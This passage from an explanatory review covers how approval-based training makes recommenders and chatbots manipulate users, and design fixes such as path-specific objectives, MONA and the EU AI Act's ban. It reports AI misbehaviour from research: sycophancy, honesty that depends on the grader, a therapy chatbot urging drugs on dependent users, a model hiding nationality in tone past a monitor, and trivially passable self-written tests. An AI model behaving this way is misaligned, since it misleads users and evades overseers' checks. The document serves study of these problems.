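The late version's honesty depended largely on whether it believed that the grader was rewarding honesty. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, had a similar result. On coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also followed the grader's preferences more as training went on, although the increase was weaker and less certain in some tasks. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much.

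Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that has only picked up high-scoring habits doesn't qualify. The therapy chatbot might predict what a dependent user will rate highly, or it might just have a habit that the note triggers. Researchers could use the same method to help distinguish these possibilities, by giving the chatbot documents that say dependent people reward blunt advice and checking whether it stops encouraging them.

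The o3 result shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks earns approval. But the result comes from programming tasks, so it doesn't show that chatbots pursue users' approval in this way. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may reason about graders when it writes code but rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users when it chats.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

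Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots in conversations of one or two turns with simulated users, which were language models told to reward bad replies. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the chatbots were not much more harmful. They never trained on real users, which would have been costly and ethically doubtful. The experiments therefore show what a chatbot can learn from flawed ratings, but not how often real users' ratings have those flaws.

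A real case soon followed. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

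OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

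That can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the users' signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply has the higher combined score as soon as the users' signal has more than half the weight of the primary one.

It is unclear how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

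Before release, OpenAI also tested the finished model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. Like the product tests of social media feeds, the user test was a second round of optimization for users' approval, and it favored the same fault as the first. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but neither the new reward signal nor the user test measured it.

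In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could help if people tire of flattery. But longer horizons also gave the simulated recommenders their incentive to change users, so the result depends largely on what OpenAI measures in the long term.

### How agreeable chatbots change beliefs

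An agreeable chatbot can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a person who wants to test a hypothesis *h*\* and asks a chatbot for more evidence. An unbiased source would draw each new piece of data *d* from the world, whatever the person believes. A sycophantic one draws it from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the data one would expect if the person were right. The person doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' rule:

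*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*)

Each agreeable example makes the person more certain of *h*\*, whether or not it is true. Yet Batista and Griffiths proved that the probability of each hypothesis, averaged over everyone who asks, does not change, so on average people get no closer to the truth.

The experiment used a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. If the numbers run from 1 to 20, 8 sequences fit the narrow guess, and 1,000 fit the true rule if numbers can repeat and come in any order. For someone who believes the sequences are drawn at random from those that fit the rule, seeing 8, 10, 12 multiplies the odds of the narrow guess over the true rule by 125. A single random sequence such as 14, 2,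 8 would have ruled out the narrow guess.

The 557 participants saw three sequences each, the first always 2, 4, 6 and the others from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Its instructions varied:

| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
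| Gave sequences that confirmed the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. This may not have been sycophancy, since 8, 10, 12 is the obvious continuation of 2, 4, 6 and the chatbot might have given it to anyone. The version told to praise people did no worse than the ordinary one, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the flattery. Either way, the chatbot didn't need a model of people's beliefs to strengthen them.

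People also tend to like the chatbots that mislead them. Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence. Participants rated its replies higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. In similar work by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became surer they were in the right and less willing to reconcile, and they trusted the chatbot more.

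Approval can favor falsehoods for reasons other than flattery. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. The chatbot changed people's beliefs in both directions. People rated it as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, so an optimizer using those ratings would have kept the misleading version. The researchers told the chatbot which side to take, so the experiment doesn't show how often training alone produces such behavior. Telling the chatbot to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

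### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how people's wants change over weeks. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity called a steering vector. About 2,000 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,500 had a single conversation.

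At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4 points. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. They did become more attached to them, feeling sadder about the conversations ending than people with cold versions did, by 6 points on average. This sadness grew over the month, while the feeling of being understood declined. The relationship-seeking versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of conversations brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health.

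Sadness grew mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so the increase may partly reflect the end of the study. People liked moderately warm versions most and became most attached to them, and the typical model released in 2025 was already warmer than neutral.

The researchers, not training, set the chatbot's warmth, but the results indicate what training on different scores would select. A score based on first impressions would favor a moderately warm chatbot, with the attachment as a by-product. Satisfaction ratings collected after a month would favor that chatbot much less. A score based on return visits could reward the attachment itself. A company might well describe any of these scores as a measure of user satisfaction.

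### How far opinions move

Most of these studies measured people during or soon after conversations the researchers had arranged. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to everyday use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. It moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

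Even large effects can fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots changed people's views by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, 1.9 points of that change remained. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power seen in such studies hasn't shown up outside them. One reason, according to Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

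These results make it unlikely that ordinary chatbots are quietly shifting most people's politics by large amounts. They are less reassuring about feedback gaming. The covert chatbot worked against each user's opinion, while a chatbot trained on approval would agree with it, giving the user less reason to resist or leave. An average can also hide a few large effects. If 2% of users had moved by 1.7 standard deviations and everyone else had not moved, the average would still have been 0.034. There is no sign that this happened, but the covert chatbot was not trained to look for such people, whereas the therapy chatbot found them because their ratings rewarded it for doing so.

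## Whether avoiding manipulation requires representing it

The news recommender that polarized its readers had no concept of manipulation. The therapy chatbot probably had something close to one and encouraged dependent users anyway. Cases like these motivate an argument with five steps:

1. When a system deals with people, changing those people can raise its training score.
2. Optimizers find what raises the score.
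3. In a system without a concept of manipulation, nothing marks some ways of changing people as off limits.
4. So an optimized system without the concept will manipulate people wherever that raises its score.
5. So a system will avoid manipulating people only if it represents non-manipulation and actively pursues it.

The cases support the premises, with some qualifications. Changing people raised the score in the simulations because researchers built them that way. On real platforms, nobody has separated the gain from changing people from the gain from better matching. Optimizers find the strategies they get credit for. Table-based Q-learning found one worth less than one extra click in thirty recommendations, but gradient descent missed the better strategy in the prediction test with two targets because it got no credit for later effects. The third premise has the strongest support, since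 the news feed and the mathematics tutor had identical click tables.

The argument has a gap between its last two steps. A chess program that trains against itself has no concept of manipulation and no use for one, because no person's state affects its score. If engineers could train a recommender so that changing its readers no longer raised its score, it would have no incentive to manipulate them either. The argument therefore also needs the premise that nobody can remove the reward for changing people without first teaching the system what manipulation is. Several research groups have tried to remove that reward without teaching the concept.

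### Giving no credit for changed tastes

Farquhar and colleagues, who reran the simulated news site, developed the most general method. It deals with what they call delicate state, meaning any part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, because there may be no acceptable ranking of beliefs for a company to reward. A market price is another, because a trading system rewarded for moving the price might be breaking the law. The designer stops crediting the system for effects that pass through delicate state, and so doesn't have to decide which beliefs or prices are good.

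Let *A* be the item a feed shows, *Z* the reader's tastes, *S* everything else the feed may influence, and *R* the clicks. The item can affect clicks along two paths:

- *A* → *S* → *R*
- *A* → *Z* → *R*

An ordinary long-horizon system gets credit for both. A path-specific objective gives credit only for the path through *S*. To score an action *a*, it lets *S* respond as it really would, but gives *Z* the values it would have had after some default action *d*:

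Ordinary score: *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*))

Path-specific score: *U*(*a*, *Z*(*d*))

Because *Z*(*d*) is the same whatever the system does, no action can raise the score by changing the reader's tastes.

Suppose a feed has two items left to show. A varied item gets 0.5 clicks at either step. The first part of a two-part story gets 0.4 clicks and makes the second part available, and the second part gets 0.7. A sensational item gets 0.3 clicks but changes the reader's tastes, so a second one gets 0.9. The default action leaves tastes as they are.

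| First item | Clicks now | Best result at the next step | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Part one of a story | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Sensational | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A myopic feed starts with the varied item, an ordinary two-step optimizer starts with the sensational one, and the path-specific optimizer starts the story. The path-specific optimizer can still plan ahead, but it isn't rewarded for the change in tastes, so its expected reward after a sensational item is only the 0.5 clicks of a varied one.

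Over multiple steps, *S* and *Z* affect each other, so the designer also has to cut the path from *S* to later values of *Z*. Otherwise, the feed could earn credit by changing the site to change the reader.

Farquhar and colleagues call the values they assign to *Z* its natural distribution and suggest three ways to estimate it. A designer can simulate how tastes would develop under a trusted policy such as random recommendations, write down a rule for how tastes usually drift, or assume they stay as they are. The estimate must not depend on the action under evaluation, because that dependence would bring the incentive back. On the simulated news site, all three methods reduced the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts.

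Experiments alone can't supply these estimates beyond a single step. A company can show a sensational item to some readers and withhold it from others, but it can't observe how the readers who saw it would have clicked if it hadn't changed their tastes. The designer therefore has to rely on a simulation or on assumptions about how people change.

Farquhar and colleagues also built an example in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path next to a river. An ordinary optimizer pushes the person into the river and earns the 10. A path-specific optimizer that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long way, because the short way earns nothing if the person is assumed to stay put. This agent avoids pushing the person even though none of its variables represents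 pushing people as wrong, so it is a very small counterexample to the claim that avoiding a bad influence requires representing it.

### Predicted clicks and human approval

Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a recommender for predicted instead of actual clicks fits this scheme, because the predictions come from a frozen model of the reader's preferences. But people's tastes also change for reasons other than the recommender, so the company will eventually have to update the model. An optimizer whose score covers several updates then regains the incentive to shape the next one.

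Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace later outcomes with a person's judgment. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the system maximizes only

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, so any foresight that training adds has to come from the overseer. They proved that such a system has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step.

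The recommender showed right-wing articles to left-wing readers because doing so led to more clicks later. Under this method, an editor would have to judge that showing such an article was a good idea. An editor who saw no good reason to show it wouldn't need to recognize it as part of a polarizing strategy, because the system would then get no credit for the later clicks.

In one of their experiments, a language model processed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

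Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to pass the nationality on in the tone of the rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and raised doubts about an English teacher with the same figures. Switching the nationalities sharply reduced its performance, so the decisions depended on nationality. A second model had the same rewards, but training gave its rewriting step no credit for the later decision. It didn't use nationality, and it scored about as well as was possible without it.

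In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured score, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had held back.

The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewrite by the result of passing it to a frozen decision-maker instead of by the overseer's judgment, the model again learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrites. A news company using the method could let editors rate an article on whether they expected it to serve a reader well, but not on whether the reader came back.

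MONA doesn't prevent all manipulation, because the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its action. It also doesn't help when a single action earns the reward, as with sycophancy and the therapy chatbot's bad advice, which won its high rating in one reply. MONA limits performance too, because the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which experts at first took for a blunder when the program AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

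### Who decides what is delicate

A designer has to draw the diagram and decide which variables to treat as delicate. On the simulated news site, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, because they assumed it is acceptable for a site to try to win loyalty through good service. As they intended, loyalty kept changing about as fast as before. A designer worried about compulsive use might have treated loyalty as delicate too.

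The two-part story raises the same question. If readers click on the second part because they want to know what happened, most editors would call that good storytelling. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a recommender that keeps people watching a long video series through the sunk cost fallacy, the feeling of having put in too much time to stop. If that feeling is why readers click on part two, and the designer classifies it as delicate, the story's path-specific total falls from 1.1 to 0.9 and the feed goes back to varied news.

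Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this a complicated ethical decision. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that there are also value judgments hidden in the natural distribution, since without the recommender, people might become more polarized, or move left or right.

The concept of manipulation has partly moved from the system to its designer, but a list of delicate states is much cruder than that concept. The list classifies parts of a person, while whether an influence is manipulative depends largely on the means. A reader may change her mind about a vaccine because she read the results of a trial or because somebody frightened her with a lie, and the same belief changes in both cases. If that belief is on the list, the system gets no credit for either change, so the designer doesn't have to know which influences are manipulative but has to give up the benefits of legitimate ones.

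That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a news feed. But the designer of a mathematics tutor would have to leave knowledge off the list and find another way to rule out bad methods of changing it.

### Ignoring a change and preventing it

Removing the incentive protects people only if the system's ordinary behavior doesn't harm them by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a state stable if it can withstand actions that aren't aimed at it. Their example is a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are already exposed to many conflicting influences.

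They also describe how stability could fail if the articles that best fit a person's current worldview are also the ones that radicalize them. Any accurate recommender would then radicalize its readers, even without an incentive to do so. One harmful example can show that a state is unstable, but showing that it is stable requires ruling out harm from every policy the system might reasonably follow.

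The agent by the river shows another limit. Suppose it moves at random 10% of the time and accidentally knocks the person into the water. At the next step it takes the short way, which is now clear, and collects the 10. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider this kind of adaptability desirable in many cases. A feed, for example, should respond when a reader takes up gardening. But the agent's objective would give it no reason to pull the person out, even if it could.

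In a footnote, Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change a person's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They think having no incentive is often better, because people should be able to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence. A feed rewarded for keeping a reader's opinions constant might hide an article that would have changed her mind. So the footnote isn't a straightforward argument for representing manipulation. A system that guards people's preferences against every change can be as intrusive as one that is rewarded for changing them, and a system that guards against only bad changes has to distinguish them from good ones.

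Incentives can also come back. Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive, for example by limiting what a system can do to people, from hiding it by training the system as if its outputs didn't affect them. Path-specific objectives hide it. Changing people's tastes would still bring the company more clicks, so the incentive could return through a product test that keeps the feed with the most return visits. A language model may also have learned manipulative habits from its training text, and changing the later rewards isn't guaranteed to remove them.

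Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that designers can't solve the problem by using models that ignore the fact that people can change. They compare this to "fairness through unawareness", in which a lender deletes race from its data and hopes its decisions will be fair. The decisions can still depend on race through other variables, such as an address, and without the race data the lender will find this harder to check. Similarly, a company's feed can change readers even if the company has no model of how it does so, and the changes are then harder to detect. This is a good reason for the company to have such a model, although the feed's auditors could use it without building it into the feed.

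### A person with several reward functions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues also built a formal model to ask what a system should maximize when it can change the person it serves. Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts, ⟨*S*, *Θ*, *A*, *T*, *R*_*θ*⟩:

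- *S* is the set of states of the outside world.
- *Θ* is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which cover anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to the world *s*′ and the cognitive state *θ*′.
- *R*_*θ*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the value that the person puts on a step when in cognitive state *θ*.

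The same step can therefore have several values, depending on which version of the person judges it. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is his ordinary self. The two versions of Bob give these values:

| | Conspiracy theories | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
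| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system shows ordinary Bob conspiracy theories at each of three steps. If we score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. If we score all three steps by ordinary Bob's preferences, the total is −300. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every version of the person that could arise.

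They compare eight objectives that would settle such cases:

| Objective | Who judges each step | What happens to ordinary Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Converted, given three steps or more | Favors making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted, even with one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
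| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Locks in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Left alone | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Left alone | Blocks good influence as well as bad |
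| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Left alone | Ignores delayed harm, such as lost trust after clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

Training recommenders on clicks with reinforcement learning comes closest to the real-time objective. Training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final objective, since people usually rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

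The frozen model of a reader's preferences corresponds to the initial objective, which locks in the preferences the reader starts with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company builds the model, the system will keep feeding him conspiracy theories and will try to revive his interest if he loses it. Retraining the model periodically may not help, because Bob will ask for more of the same if he is still a conspiracy theorist. Optimizing either the initial objective or the natural one also pushes Derek, the would-be poet, into a life he would hate.

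ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", is the paper's own attempt to permit good influence. A policy qualifies if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. The system then picks a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This protects Bob, because his ordinary self objects to the conspiracy theories. It permits influence that every version of him would welcome, but the versions of a person often disagree, and a single objection blocks a change.

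Carroll, Foote and colleagues then replace Bob with Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. Tired Diana doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the nudges, including at times when she is tired. Her example uses exactly the same numbers as Bob's, so the two problems are mathematically identical. Any objective that gets Diana to exercise therefore also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A designer can choose by hand to obey energetic Diana and ordinary Bob, but no general formula can make that choice.

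Anyone who thinks the system should nudge Diana but not Bob has to find the difference outside the model. The difference may be that the conspiracy theories are false, that they bypass Bob's judgment, or that Diana would have agreed to the nudges on a better day. This is a much stronger case for representing manipulation than the five-step argument, because it doesn't depend on whether training rewards the influence. Even a system with no incentive to change people needs to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if it is supposed to help Diana.

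What the system should represent is less clear. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest letting people evaluate changes in themselves directly, so that Diana could tell the trainer in advance to push her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform might ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Approval afterwards is weak evidence on its own, because Bob would also approve once converted. People may also reject their advance wishes later. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and help her order some. Even if nobody has manipulated Alice, it isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow.

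Carroll, Foote and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to handle changing preferences. A language model might do the same. It has learned the word "manipulation" from millions of uses, as people do, and may apply it sensibly without a formal definition.

### Why having the concept is not sufficient

The trained therapy chatbot said that recommending drugs was never excusable, but it still recommended them to dependent users. A concept protects people only if it affects which actions the system takes and training doesn't reward the system more for acting against it.

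One way to use the concept in training is to build a detector and subtract a penalty whenever it detects manipulation. The loan experiment shows how this can fail. The monitor did represent the forbidden information, since it recognized mentions of nationality, and the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning incurred almost no penalties, but the model still conveyed nationality. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality. So the experiment shows that a detector can fail to stop a rewarded behavior, and is weaker evidence that detectors cause models to hide such behavior. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect that more capable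 systems trained against a monitor could learn to evade it.

Penalizing recognized manipulation leaves the reward for unrecognized influence in place, so a strong optimizer will keep searching for whatever the detector misses. If that reward is removed, a rough concept of manipulation may be good enough, because it only has to catch accidents and habits picked up from training text. This is a reason to remove the reward first, even in systems that have the concept. For a news feed, it may be enough to remove the reward and then measure the effects on readers. A tutor or therapy chatbot has to influence people to do its job, so for these systems it seems that somebody has to represent the difference between good and bad influence.

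### The AI Act's test for manipulation

European regulators have to classify influences without knowing what a system represents. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the EU's AI Act bans a manipulative technique only if it has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and significant harm must be likely. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that all these conditions must be met.

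The ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques but also to their "effect", so it is unclear whose purpose counts. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the purpose need not be a human's. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the AI system only has to deploy the manipulative techniques.

The therapy chatbot would be a strong candidate for the ban if a company released it, because it exploited the trust of dependent users and the likely harm was severe. The ban would be much harder to apply to the ten-step news feed. The European Commission's guidelines exempt incidental effects, but that exemption would hardly apply to the feed, because its plan depends on changing the reader. However, a reader who has come to enjoy sensational headlines may still be able to make informed decisions, and a court might not regard the extra clicks as significant harm. The guidelines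 also call for a narrow reading of the bans, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban doesn't require a system to have a concept of manipulation. The guidelines make the provider responsible. They expect the provider of a chatbot, for example, to take proportionate measures before release against manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. These measures could include safe and ethical design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and transparency for users. A company could try to comply by training the chatbot to recognize manipulation, removing the reward for it, or filtering the chatbot's replies.

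Regulators have little experience with bans on manipulation. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, but they said there were too few concrete cases to judge whether the bans work. The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it have applied only since August 2026.
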